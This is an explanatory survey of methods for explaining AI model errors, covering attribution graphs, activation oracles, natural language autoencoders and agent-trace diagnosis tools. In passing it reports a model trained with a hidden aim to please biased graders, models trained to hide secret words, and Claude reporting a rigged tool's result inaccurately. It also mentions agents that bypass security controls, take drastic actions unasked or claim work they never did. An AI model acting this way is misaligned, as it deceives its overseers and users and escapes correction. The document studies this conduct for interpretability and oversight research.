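
Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases were chosen from these successes, and even they cover only a small part of what the model did. An explanation tool built on this method would have to leave most questions unanswered or risk presenting a weak graph as a finding.

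The method takes as given which earlier tokens the model attended to and traces only what happened afterwards, so it can't explain why the model attended to them. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, Claude correctly answered a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended by choosing option B, 1945. The graph shows that Claude answered B because a feature marked the text after B, but not how the model identified 1945 as the right year. If the answer had been wrong, a user would learn from such a graph only that the model picked B because it had settled on B. The same problem would arise when a model draws on the wrong passage of a retrieved document, since attention determines which passage it uses. Removing passages, as ContextCite does, is the better method there.

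The graphs also show only active features. In the Karpathy case, the key event was that the "can't answer" features stayed inactive. The researchers found these features by comparing prompts with known and unknown names, so they already suspected where to look. A tool that automatically listed the most active features behind the wrong paper would have missed them.

The transcoder is also an imperfect copy. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced part of a smaller, 18-layer model with a transcoder, the modified model chose the same next token as the original in half of the test cases. For the graph of a single prompt, they add correction terms that make the outputs match exactly, but nobody can interpret these terms. When a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitals, the graph showed almost nothing but correction terms for the scrambled words, and the researchers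 couldn't trace why the model had refused. Unusual inputs are likely to cause model errors, so the method may work least well on the outputs that users most want explained.

The work is also slow. Anthropic estimates that it takes a few hours of human effort for prompts of only tens of words, while a conversation with a reasoning model can run to thousands of words. According to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, researchers from five organizations, including Google DeepMind, have replicated and extended the method. This helps outsiders study openly released models, but it doesn't help someone with a question about a closed model.

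### Names for neurons and features

The user reads the labels rather than the numbers, so a bad label can make an explanation fail even if the graph is right. Choi and colleagues report that their model-written descriptions match the quality of a human expert's on automated measures, and that a model of only 8 billion parameters can produce them cheaply. Ameisen and colleagues tried automatic labels on their own features and generally found human ones more reliable. The two teams labelled different things in different models, so the results don't strictly conflict. Even if human labels are more reliable, no person could label every neuron in a large model, so a tool for everyday use would have to rely on model-written ones.

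People also mislabel features. Ameisen and colleagues looked at sample texts and took one feature to mean "the sum ends in 5". They later ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 and saw that the feature responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Researchers can check an arithmetic feature this way because they can list every case, but they can't do this for a feature labelled "unknown name" or "Bible verse".

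The samples for a feature can look odd. Lindsey and colleagues found the 6-and-9 feature active in tables of astronomical measurements and in citations of the journal *Polymer*. In one citation, the volume number was 36 and the year before the journal's founding was 1959, so adding the two gives the year of publication, 1995. When they replaced the feature with one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. Someone who had seen only the citations might have labelled the feature "chemistry references". If it contributed to a wrong total on an invoice, that label would lead to the user being wrongly told that the model had confused the invoice with a chemistry paper.

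Labels can also differ between prompts even when the cause is the same. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with the word "during", and found no feature that was active in all of them. Two users with the same underlying error might therefore see different explanations. Grouping related features by hand hides this problem, but deciding which features belong together is another human judgment.

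Researchers have also trained models to turn activations into sentences rather than short labels. They have used this approach on newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6, though the descriptions sometimes contain false claims too.

### When an intervention succeeds or fails

Removing an error by suppressing a feature doesn't prove that the feature caused it, as a test on a model with a hidden aim shows. For an earlier study, researchers had trained the model to give answers that fit the known biases of the programs that score answers during training. One of these biases favored recipes containing chocolate. Asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the features for these biases, the answer changed to "vegetables".

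In the attribution graph, most of the support for chocolate came from ordinary cooking features, which training had apparently connected directly to the word. The path through the bias features was weak, but it contributed enough to change the answer. If an answer has support of 10 and its nearest rival has 9, removing any contribution larger than 1 will change the answer. The intervention therefore seems to confirm that the model recommended chocolate to please its graders, and a user might be told so, even though the bias features were not the main cause.

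The opposite mistake is to dismiss a feature because suppressing it doesn't change the answer. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) studied GPT-2 small, a small model from 2019, on sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should continue with the name that appeared only once. A sparse autoencoder found features that responded very strongly to particular names. Suppressing one of them lowered the model's preference for the right name by about 0.7, compared with an average preference of 3.73. Yet with fifteen suppressed together, the model was still right on 98% of the prompts. The features contributed to the answer, but the model had other ways to reach it.

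Munigety also found that the most selective features, which a person would be most likely to name as the cause, tended to have less effect on the answer (a correlation of −0.56). When the wording of the prompts changed, the features responded much as before but had considerably less effect. A panel that shows the same label after a user rephrases a question may therefore be showing a feature that no longer has much effect on the answer. Munigety argues that such partial causes are typical of language models, but the study covers only one simple task on a very small model, which is too little to establish this. It also examines right answers, not wrong ones. Still, it shows that a feature can be strongly active without having much effect on the answer, and tools that rank neurons by activity alone do not account for this.

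The details of an intervention affect how much it proves. Some of Anthropic's changes were several times larger than the features' normal activity, and pushing a model that far from its usual state may cause effects that played no part in the original error. Ameisen and colleagues also typically tried several ranges of layers and reported the one with the largest effect. Some of the effects on other features automatically agree with the graph because the method holds the earlier layers fixed, so Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in the model's output. In a broader check, the influence between features in the graph correlated at 0.72 with the effect of suppressing the first feature of each pair, but predictions were much less accurate across many layers.

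Fixing an error by suppressing a feature is more convincing evidence of the cause if adding the feature also creates the error where there was none. The known-name account has evidence in both directions, but the 21-point gain from removing the Bible-verse neurons shows only the effect of removal. Comparing the intervention with equally large changes to unrelated features also helps, as in Cox and colleagues' steering experiment, since almost any disturbance might change a fragile wrong answer. For the same reason, correcting one answer by suppressing a feature is little evidence of whether the change would repair other answers or damage them.

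An internal explanation is best supported when it predicts something that anyone can check without seeing inside the model. Changing the suggested answer in the cosine problem didn't require access to Claude's activations, so a user could have done it in a new chat. But without the graph, a user would have had little reason to suspect the hint, because Claude's written steps looked like an ordinary calculation.

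## Translating internal activations into sentences

Reading an attribution graph takes a trained researcher a few hours. Two newer methods use a language model to describe activations in ordinary prose. Activation oracles answer a researcher's questions about activations, while natural language autoencoders describe them without being given a question. Their output is much closer to something a user could read, so its accuracy matters more.

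### Asking questions about activations

*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes language models trained to accept another model's activations as part of their input. Such a model, called an oracle, is a copy of the model under study with further training. A researcher runs the original model on a prompt and records its activations at some of the tokens. The researcher then writes a prompt for the oracle that contains the layer number, a placeholder for each recorded activation and a question. For three tokens of a film review, the oracle's prompt might contain "Layer 18", three question marks and "Is this a positive sentiment?"

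The software adds each recorded activation to the oracle's own activation at the matching placeholder, early in the oracle's layers. If h is the oracle's activation and v the recorded one, the result is

h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

where ‖h‖ is the length of h. The recorded activation keeps its direction but takes on the length of h, so activations from different sources arrive at a similar scale.

Nobody can look up what an activation means, so Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracles on questions that could be answered from the text that produced the activations. Some questions concern the system prompt, such as what tone it tells the assistant to adopt. Others are yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a statement is true. In a third task, the oracle receives activations from a few tokens and writes the tokens that came just before or after them. Training used about a million examples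 and took only ten hours on one chip for a model with 8 billion parameters.

The researchers tested the oracles on models trained to keep secrets. Some of these models gave hints about a word, such as "moon", but never wrote it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals, so it was much better but still usually wrong. On one of the three kinds of secret, it did worse than having the model complete a sentence beginning "The secret is", which needs no access to activations.

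Having to ask a question is a drawback when the cause of an error is unknown. Someone who suspects that a model read 9.11 as a date can ask the oracle whether it did, but the word "date" in the question may be enough to prompt a yes. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained their own oracles and found that simple rewordings of a question moved the scores by up to ten points. When they asked one oracle about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks, it gave a confident but made-up reason involving memorable brand names. They think their basic training recipe probably made both problems worse.

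### Describing an activation and rebuilding it

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic developed natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in text and need neither questions nor known answers. Each autoencoder consists of two adapted copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives a single activation and writes four or five short passages about it. The other, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from those passages alone. Training rewards the verbalizer when the rebuilt activation closely matches the original.

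The reconstruction error is the sum of the squared differences between the original activation h and the rebuilt one ĥ. The fraction of variance explained, or FVE, compares this error with what the reconstructor would get by always guessing the average activation h̄:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose the activations for two texts are (3, 1) and (1, 3), and the reconstructor returns (2.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 2.5). Each squared error is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. Guessing the average, (2, 2), would give an error of 1² + 1² = 2 each time. The fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75. A value of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the descriptions were no more useful than guessing the average.

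Before the main training, both copies learn from Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of text snippets. This gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, which the main training raises to between 0.6 and 0.8. In some early runs without the summaries, the verbalizer's text became garbled even though the FVE rose. The summaries, and a penalty for straying too far from their style, therefore keep the text readable. The reconstruction score requires neither readable English nor true descriptions.

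The descriptions can still capture something that affects the output. After Claude Opus 4.6 read the first line of a couplet about someone grabbing a carrot, the verbalizer's description of its activation mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the description to one about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to Claude's activations. Claude then stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and usually chose "mouse" or "house", though the steering worked cleanly only about half the time.

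### Why Claude answered in the wrong language

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, Spanish, Arabic or another language. One message that mentioned vodka received a Russian answer, and still did when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The verbalizer's descriptions of Claude's activations also referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared.

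Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then examined five conversations, each with a switch to a different language. In all five, the language of the coming answer appeared in the descriptions well before Claude began to use it, while other foreign languages almost never appeared. The descriptions suggested that Claude was fixated on the idea that the user was not a native English speaker. Nothing in the message reasonably supported that idea, so the researchers suspected faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

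This is strong evidence for the cause, though not proof. Removing words from the message could have ruled out vodka as the cause but would not have pointed to the training data. Searching for matching training text would not have helped either, because there was no false statement to look for. The descriptions, by contrast, gave the researchers a particular fault to search for. A user could do little with the finding beyond asking for an answer in English, but Anthropic could repair the data.

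In another case, Claude had to use a calculation tool for a sum whose correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, although its instructions were to report results accurately. The descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out 491 before calling the tool and had relied on that answer. An attribution graph supported this, since features for a number ending in 91 were active while Claude was still reading the problem.

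The method is less dependable when nobody knows what to look for. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of the method, reports a test on the model whose hidden aim led it to recommend chocolate in recipes. An AI auditor that could read the descriptions, but not the training data, found the aim in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% without the descriptions.

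### Invented details and high cost

The descriptions often contain false details. For the couplet about the carrot, one description included the quotation "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the prompt. For a text on Korean historical records, the verbalizer's output included a source that the text didn't mention. Such errors are usually related to the subject of the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about the general theme were true more often than statements about names or quotations. Statements repeated in the descriptions of several nearby tokens were also more reliable. The researchers therefore recommend reading for themes and checking any conclusion by another method.

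Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that with more training, the FVE rose but the rate of false statements stayed roughly flat and the quality of the writing declined. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports a worse trend in Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models, where standard training made descriptions more useful for predicting the model's behaviour but also added more and more unsupported details. The paper proposes training the verbalizer on the whole range of activations that would fit a description, instead of a single one. This keeps the gain in usefulness and slows the growth in unsupported details, but does not remove them.

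The amount of computation required also limits the method. The verbalizer generates about 500 tokens for every activation, so describing each token of a 200-token answer would produce 100,000 tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token in conversations longer than about 10,000 tokens. Someone investigating a long conversation has to choose which tokens to examine, and may miss the relevant ones.

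### Identifying an activation without explaining it

A good reconstruction shows that a description contains enough information to rebuild the activation. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (July 2026) argues that it shows nothing more, and that this limit comes from the training objective, regardless of the model or its size. Rewarding the verbalizer for well-grounded statements raised the score but did not help, because the increase came from a change in which sentences the measure counted. Šekrst and Geld developed the objection further in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (October 2026).

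A description might state that an activation occurs with words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first part identifies the activation, and the second explains what it does. If the reconstructor can rebuild the activation from the first part alone, deleting the explanation will not lower the score. Replacing the explanation with a false one, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, will lower the score only as far as the new wording changes the rebuilt activation. A description with a false explanation can therefore still score well.

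Changing the activation and watching the output would be a real test, as when researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones. The carrot couplet passed such a test. Šekrst and Geld accept that result but point out that the evidence came from steering Claude, and that the reconstruction score could have been just as high without it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had some evidence that the score responds to truth. When they deleted single statements from descriptions, removing a true one harmed the reconstruction more than removing a false one, though the effect was noisy. Šekrst and Geld reply that all these statements concerned the text Claude was reading, so the experiment didn't test any explanation of what Claude was doing. False statements close to the topic also helped the reconstruction more than unrelated ones, as one would expect if the score rises with closeness to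 the topic.

The same distinction applies to the wrong-language case. The descriptions reliably identified Russian, but "Claude believes the user is Russian" is an explanation, and an expectation that the answer will be in Russian could produce similar descriptions. The faulty training examples would teach either one, so finding them confirms where the behaviour came from but not what the activation represented.

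In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) tested how well reconstruction distinguishes true descriptions from false ones, using a publicly released autoencoder for the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. He gave the reconstructor different descriptions and checked which one produced the closest match to the real activation. The correct description produced a closer match than descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. He then had another model change a single claim in the correct description, for instance by turning a question about trademark compliance into one about copyright. The original produced the closer match only 60.2% of the time, with a 95% interval of 47% to 73%. Guessing would give 50%, so the result could be chance.

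| Change to the description | Average increase in the reconstruction's error |
|---|---|
| One claim made false, with one or two words changed | 0.06° |
| Light rewording, with every claim kept | 1.78° |
| Replaced by the description of another conversation | 23.86° |

These angles measure how much further the rebuilt activation points from the real one. Rewording a description without changing its meaning added about thirty times as much error as making it false. Someone asking for legal help would care much more about the difference between trademark and copyright than about the wording.

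The experiment's main comparison used only 35 conversations, and the results may make the descriptions look worse than they are. Denamganaï assumed that each original description was true, but verbalizers invent details. If "trademark" was itself an invention, the comparison was between two false claims, and no judge could have done better than chance. But the reconstructor had an advantage over any human reader, because the test compared its output with the real activation. Denamganaï also tested only claims that anyone could check against the conversation, so claims about the model's processing, which would explain an error, remain untested.

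### Shared assumptions and blind spots

Verbalizers and oracles start as copies of the model they describe, so they can share its misconceptions. Suppose a medical assistant confuses two drugs with similar names. Its verbalizer may confuse them too and describe an activation for one drug as though it were for the other. The reconstructor, another copy, could then turn the wrong name back into the right activation, and the score would not reflect the mistake. Šekrst and Geld similarly point out that a verbalizer inherits the words its model has learned to use about itself. The summaries used in early training add another model's assumptions, because Claude Opus 4.5 wrote them under instructions to say what a language model must be "thinking about".

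A verbalizer might also guess the nearby text and comment on it, without using anything else in the activation. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) calls this the usual objection to methods that read activations in natural language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found some descriptions that quoted the prompt word for word, though these did not dominate.

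*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence against this objection. The researchers combined activations arithmetically, as in king minus man plus woman, which should give something close to queen. The model had not produced the combined activation from any text, so the verbalizer had no passage to reconstruct. When the researchers used activations from the words themselves, 80% to 87% of descriptions across four models named the expected word, and the subtracted word almost never appeared. This shows that the verbalizer reads activations, at least for simple word relations, but not that it can explain a model's decision.

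The same study found that an autoencoder usually still works after the original model gets a little more training, so a company might not need a new one for every small update. Training an oracle on the updated model can even be harmful. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained versions of Qwen3-8B to hint at one of five secret words without writing it. They then trained oracles on activations from different versions and asked each oracle to name the secret.

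| Model whose activations the oracle learned from | Named the secret word exactly |
|---|---|
| Original model, with no secret | 94% |
| Version with a different secret word | 71% |
| Version with the same secret word | 35% |

The oracle with the most exposure to a secret word was the worst at reporting it, and the loss was specific to that word. When a model had both "leaf" and "moon" as secrets, an oracle trained on a "leaf" model tended to miss "leaf" but report "moon", and the reverse was true for one trained on a "moon" model. Probes could still find the missing word in the oracle's own activations, so the information had reached the oracle. Undoing the extra training in some of the middle layers partly restored the answer. The oracle may learn to ignore a concept that is present in every training example because it doesn't help distinguish one answer from another.

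These figures come from the models that hinted most freely and had trained only on the word game. With models that refused to discuss their secret, all the oracles did worse and the differences were smaller. The study covers one base model and five simple words, and nobody has shown the same effect for the causes of ordinary errors. If it occurs there, it would affect the most persistent faults. For example, an oracle trained on a model that constantly mistakes decimals for dates might be the least likely to mention dates. An oracle's failure to mention a cause is therefore weak evidence against that cause, and an oracle trained on an earlier version of the model is worth querying too.

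### Whether the text is fit for users

Neither an oracle's answer nor a verbalizer's description is fit to show to users unchecked as the reason for an error. Users could catch an invented quotation by looking at their own conversation, but they cannot check a statement about the model's processing. The way companies present the method makes this worse. Anthropic describes activations as encoding Claude's "thoughts", and Neuronpedia (2026), which hosts a public demonstration, promises a model's "internal thoughts in plain English". Anthropic warns in its announcement that descriptions can be wrong, but a user who sees one beside a failed answer would probably not have read the warning.

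The rigged calculation shows how an isolated sentence could mislead. Some descriptions referred to deception, but only at the token where Claude gave its answer, not before. The researchers concluded that Claude had registered the mismatch rather than planned to deceive. If a product had displayed the most striking description, the user would have read that the assistant was lying.

Šekrst and Geld propose three conditions for using sentences generated from a model's activations as evidence. Developers should test a sample of the explanations by changing the activations, keep the identifying and explaining parts of each description in separate fields, and require stronger checks when a mistake would do more harm. They also want the known rate of false statements published with the descriptions. This would work well for auditors, but for users it would be simpler to leave out any explanation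 that nobody has tested, since a warning label is easy to ignore and an error rate doesn't show which statements are wrong.

The text can already help developers guess what caused an error. A developer could run the verbalizer on the few tokens before the error, look for a recurring theme, and edit the prompt or activations to see whether the error goes away. The wrong-language investigation went much the same way. At the end of it, a developer could safely tell a user that faulty training examples had taught the assistant to answer some English messages in other languages. That explanation rests on the training examples themselves, so it would hold even if every description had been wrong.

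## Explaining why an agent's run failed

An agent is a language model connected to software, called the harness, that lets it take many actions in a row, such as searching the web, editing files and running code. When a run fails, the mistake that caused it may have happened many steps before the user could see any sign of a problem. The evidence of what went wrong is in the trace, a log of the agent's messages, tool calls and tool results, which can have hundreds of entries.

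Suppose a shop owner asks an agent to add up this year's sales from a folder of spreadsheets and save a report. At step 4, the agent opens last year's file. At step 9, a tool result shows the file's date, but the agent keeps using it. At step 30, it saves a report with the wrong total. The owner sees only the report, and the arithmetic in it is correct. An explanation has to identify the mistake at step 4 or the missed chance to catch it at step 9, even though the twenty or so steps after that introduced no new errors.

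Runs can also end the same way for different reasons. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a missing report. If the agent did the calculation but stopped without saving the result, a reminder to save might help. If it tried to save and the command failed, the agent may need permission to write to the folder.

### Finding the decisive step

A full explanation of why the sales report was wrong would split the log into steps, identify the decisive one, classify the failure, describe how it led to the wrong total, and propose a fix, such as naming the right file in the request.

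*Diagnosing with Insights*, by Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026), describes AgentScope, a tool for the first three of these tasks. It turns the log into a graph with one node per step and uses a language model to label each step with its purpose, what the agent did and whether information was missing. It then runs a separate check for each kind of failure. One check uses a language model to assess whether a tool call fits the purpose stated just before it. The checks can flag several possible failures, and AgentScope selects the one whose consequences best explain the bad outcome.

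People can disagree about which step was decisive. The first mistake in the sales example came at step 4, but the agent could still have recovered at step 9. Who&When, a public collection of 184 failed runs with human labels, generally marks the first mistake. AgentScope looks for the mistake with the greatest effect on the outcome, because capable agents often repair early mistakes. Both answers can help the owner, who could give the file's name to prevent the mistake at step 4, or tell the agent to check dates so that it can recover at step 9.

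AgentScope identified the exact labelled step in 22% to 26% of the Who&When runs from hand-built agent systems, depending on the model it used. When a model read the whole trace at once and picked a step, it was right in only 3% to 5%. A simpler method, in which the model judges the trace one step at a time, did about as well as AgentScope when both used GPT-5.1. AgentScope had a much clearer lead on 303 runs in which Bi and colleagues had planted errors, scoring 28% to 35% while the other methods scored at most 18%. The planted errors came from the same list of categories that AgentScope checks for, which probably helped it. Even on these runs, its answer fell within three steps of the right one only about half the time. At these accuracy rates, a product that confidently named one decisive step would usually be wrong.

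A more direct test is to correct the suspected step, rerun the agent from there and see whether it succeeds. One success proves little, though, because an agent can succeed at a task once and fail when it repeats it, as *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) points out.

Restarting the run several times on either side of the suspected step would give better evidence. If the agent succeeds in eight of ten runs restarted just before step 9, but in only one of ten restarted just after it, the run lost most of its chance of success at step 9. This test requires a copy of the files and databases as they stood at each restart point, which is easy to keep for a folder of spreadsheets but much harder for a live website or a production database like the one Replit's agent deleted.

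### Two sets of failure categories

Sorting failures into categories lets a tool offer a standard remedy for each category, but tools use different categories. Joshi (2026), in *XAI for Coding Agent Failures*, built a coding agent on GPT-4 and ran it 87 times on short programming problems. It failed 32 times, and Joshi sorted the failures into five categories. The table lists these beside the closest of AgentScope's ten categories. The matches are approximate, since neither paper compares its categories with the other's.

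| Joshi's category | Failed runs | Closest AgentScope category |
|---|---|---|
| Planning: broke the problem down wrongly | 1 | None |
| Code generation: wrote faulty logic | 2 | None |
| Testing: did not run validation tests | 2 | Stopped too early |
| Understanding: misread the requirements | 9 | Did not follow instructions, or overlooked earlier information |
| Iterative refinement: reached the limit without progress | 18 | Repeated earlier steps |

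Joshi's categories follow the stages of programming, while AgentScope's follow the parts of an agent: its reasoning, its control of the run and its actions. AgentScope therefore has categories for calling a tool incorrectly and for choosing an action that contradicts the stated plan, which Joshi's list lacks. If an agent kept calling a tool with the wrong arguments until time ran out, Joshi's categories would record the failure as reaching the time limit, while AgentScope's could record the incorrect calls, which are closer to something a developer can fix.

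Joshi's largest category describes how a run ended more than why. Joshi capped runs at 1, 2, 5 or 10 rounds, and reports that caps of one or two caused failures even when the agent's approach was sound. Some of the 18 runs may therefore have failed because of the experiment's settings.

The paper also contradicts itself about planning. The table of categories lists one planning failure in 32 runs (3%), but the discussion puts planning failures at 43.8% and recommends better prompts to prevent them. That percentage equals 14 of the 32 runs, the number outside the largest category, so the discussion probably counts all of these as planning failures. A developer who relied on the discussion would work on planning, although misread requirements were nine times as common in the table.

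Broad categories can hide many causes, even when the counts are right. Huang and colleagues sorted 961 agent failures into eight fixed categories and put 264 of them under incomplete work. When they grouped the failures by cause instead, those 264 fell into 163 groups. Telling a user that the agent did not finish is therefore a poor explanation, and the user usually knows it already.

### Tools that reorganize the trace

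For *XAGEN*, Wang, Koh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 people at a multinational organization who worked with teams of agents. Seven were developers, and two were experts in other fields with little knowledge of AI. Interviewees complained that agents kept going after something had clearly gone wrong, and that it was hard to tell which agent had caused a success or failure. One interviewee sometimes waited ten minutes for a run to finish before seeing whether a fix had worked.

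XAgen is a tool that turns the log of a run into a flowchart of agents, tasks and tools. A language model scores each task's output against the task's goal and gives reasons for the score. Users can add comments, which the model takes into account, and can change the agents' instructions before running them again.

Eight people from the same organization tried to repair two deliberately faulty workflows, one for web design and one for academic writing. They rated XAgen above raw logs combined with a commercial monitoring tool, and liked the flowchart best. Wang and colleagues collected only ratings and comments, and did not measure whether people found the right cause or how well the repairs worked. The study therefore shows little more than that a few users preferred XAgen.

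*DiLLS* (Sheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring diagnosis. Its tool arranges a run in three layers. The top layer shows the agents' plans and where they got stuck, the middle layer shows the operations within each part of a plan, and the bottom layer shows the original log. A developer can start with a failed plan and open only the parts that matter.

Twelve developers each examined two failed runs for up to 20 minutes, one with DiLLS and one with a chronological log. They reported an average of 3.67 failures with DiLLS and 2.25 with the log. The gain was clearest for bad plans and skipped actions, which are hard to spot one log entry at a time. Their average confidence was 4.50 out of 5 with DiLLS and 3.42 with the log.

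However, Sheng and colleagues had no answer key, so a longer list could include more false alarms. Participants did agree with one another more when they used DiLLS. With it, 58% of the failures reported for a run were found by all three people assigned to that run, compared with 20% with the log. This is encouraging, but the tool's summaries may have led everyone to the same places, whether or not those were the real causes. Nobody tested the proposed fixes.

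*From Watching to Steering* (2026) tested a different trace display with ten multiple-choice questions about real coding runs, so each answer was right or wrong. Participants scored 95% with the display and 76% with the coding tool's own log. This is better evidence that reorganizing a trace helps people understand it, although participants could choose from the listed answers instead of having to think of possible causes themselves.

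Higher user confidence doesn't by itself show that an explanation is good. In three user studies, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people missed errors in long lists of steps, and that shorter summaries could hide them. A new interface that let users navigate the details raised their confidence, especially when they were wrong.

### A closer look at Joshi's user study

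In Joshi's study, ten software developers and ten people in non-technical jobs each examined three failed runs. For one run, they had only the raw trace. For another, they also asked a general-purpose model of their choice why the agent failed and how to fix it. For the remaining run, they had Joshi's report, which contained a flowchart, the cause of the failure, the smallest change that would have avoided it, and recommended fixes.

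| Group and measure | Raw trace | General model's explanation | Joshi's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical: accuracy on the root cause | 42% | 68% | 89% |
| Technical: quality of proposed fix (1–5) | 2.6 | 3.4 | 4.3 |
| Technical: confidence (1–7) | 3.2 | 4.8 | 6.1 |
| Non-technical: accuracy on the root cause | 18% | 52% | 76% |
| Non-technical: quality of proposed fix (1–5) | 1.4 | 2.8 | 3.8 |
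| Non-technical: confidence (1–7) | 2.1 | 4.2 | 5.6 |

Participants had to state what went wrong, why it happened and what would fix it, and the report answered all three questions. The expert reviewers who scored the fixes noted that the better ones drew directly on the report's recommendations. The fix score therefore partly measures how well people passed on advice they had just read, and it can't show that understanding the failure helped them work out a fix. A version of the report without recommendations would have tested that.

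The comparison with the general model is fairer on this point, because the general model's explanation was also supposed to include a fix. But Joshi's report differed from that explanation in several ways, including the flowchart, the fixed structure and the list of categories, so we can't tell from the study which of these made the difference.

The accuracy figures are also hard to interpret. Each person saw one failure per condition, so if answers had been marked only right or wrong, each group of ten could only have scored a multiple of 10%. Joshi must have given partial credit to get scores of 42% and 89%, but does not explain how. The runs had at most ten rounds each, so the results may not apply to a trace with hundreds of entries.

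The report's effect on speed is easier to accept, because a prepared diagnosis should save people reading time. Technical participants took an average of 3.0 minutes to understand a failure with the report and 8.4 minutes with the raw trace.

Nobody tested what happens when the report is wrong. Joshi's automatic classifier chose the right category for 26 of the 32 failures, so about one report in five would start from the wrong category. Joshi does not state whether participants saw any of these reports. People who were as confident in a wrong report as in a correct one would make the wrong repair faster than if they had read the log.

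### Turning an explanation into new tasks

Huang and colleagues test whether an explanation predicts the agent's behaviour on other tasks. Their system, ProbeAgent, writes each explanation in four parts: what the agent did wrong or left out, at what point, under what condition, and what it should have done instead. If a report is missing, for example, the explanation might be that the agent stopped after the calculation on a task that required a file, and that it should have written the file.

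ProbeAgent then builds what Huang and colleagues call sibling tasks, which keep the suspected condition but change the surroundings. If the original task was to analyse a spreadsheet and save the result, a sibling might be to query a database and save the answer in another format. The same agent attempts each sibling, normally three times, and a language model judges whether the same error has recurred. If the agent saves the file but gets the sum wrong, that is a different error and doesn't count as a recurrence.

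The new tasks have to be sound, or the agent could fail because of a bad test. ProbeAgent checks that a reference solution passes each task and that doing nothing fails it. A separate AI reviewer then looks for hidden requirements and shortcuts. In 1,451 rounds of building tasks, the first two checks rejected 349 candidates and the reviewer rejected another 638. When Huang and colleagues inspected 20 finished tasks by hand, six still had a wrong expected answer or an ambiguous output format.

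Of 239 proposed explanations, 119 reached sibling testing before the budget ran out.

| Result on the sibling tasks | Explanations |
|---|---|
| Error recurred in at least two-thirds of them | 20 |
| Error recurred in some, but fewer than two-thirds | 26 |
| Error never recurred | 48 |
| Fewer than three siblings tested, so no verdict | 25 |

Of the 94 explanations with a verdict, about a fifth described a consistent habit of the agent, and half described an error that never recurred. This is a good reason not to generalize from one trace. A user who reads that "this agent forgets to save its work" may start adding reminders to every request because of an error that happened once.

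The explanation can be true even if the error never recurs. The agent may have stopped early in the original run for exactly the stated reason, with some detail of that task contributing. The error may also fail to recur by chance. An agent that makes an error in 20% of its runs has a 13% chance of not making it in nine attempts.

Recurrence is also weaker evidence of a cause than it seems, because every sibling contains the suspected condition. An agent that often stops early on all kinds of tasks would repeat the error on the siblings, even if the need to save a file had nothing to do with it. Running the agent on tasks without the condition would reveal this. ProbeAgent also doesn't apply the proposed correction to see whether the error disappears, whereas Karvonen and colleagues did so by renaming the parameters of randomNum.

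The same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, built the tasks, reviewed them, explained the failures and judged whether they recurred, so a mistaken assumption could survive every stage. In a partial check, two human annotators accepted 90% of the descriptions that ProbeAgent had assigned to 30 failures and rejected 83% of similar descriptions taken from other groups. This shows that the descriptions usually fit what happened in the run, but not that they identify why the run failed.

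### Which failures users notice

An explanation given only on request doesn't help a user who doesn't know that anything went wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes failed visibly and sometimes produced a silent defect, a fault in work that looked fine. Participants who missed the silent defects were often highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others saw evidence of the defect but misread it. Developers may check even less in everyday work. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews in which 17 developers described spot-checking an agent's work instead of reviewing all of it.

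In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) studied a wider range of failures, including runs that finish the task in a way the user did not want. They developed a list of 23 kinds of failure from 163,487 Reddit posts about agents. They then asked 73 experienced users to each read short scenarios about five of these kinds and rate how serious each failure was and how easy it would be to notice.

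The failures they considered most serious were generally those they expected to be hardest to notice, with a rank correlation of −0.61 across the 23 kinds. Examples include bypassing a security control, taking a drastic action without asking, and reporting work the agent never did. One Reddit user described an agent that claimed to have updated 15 files, but the user later found that one had not changed.

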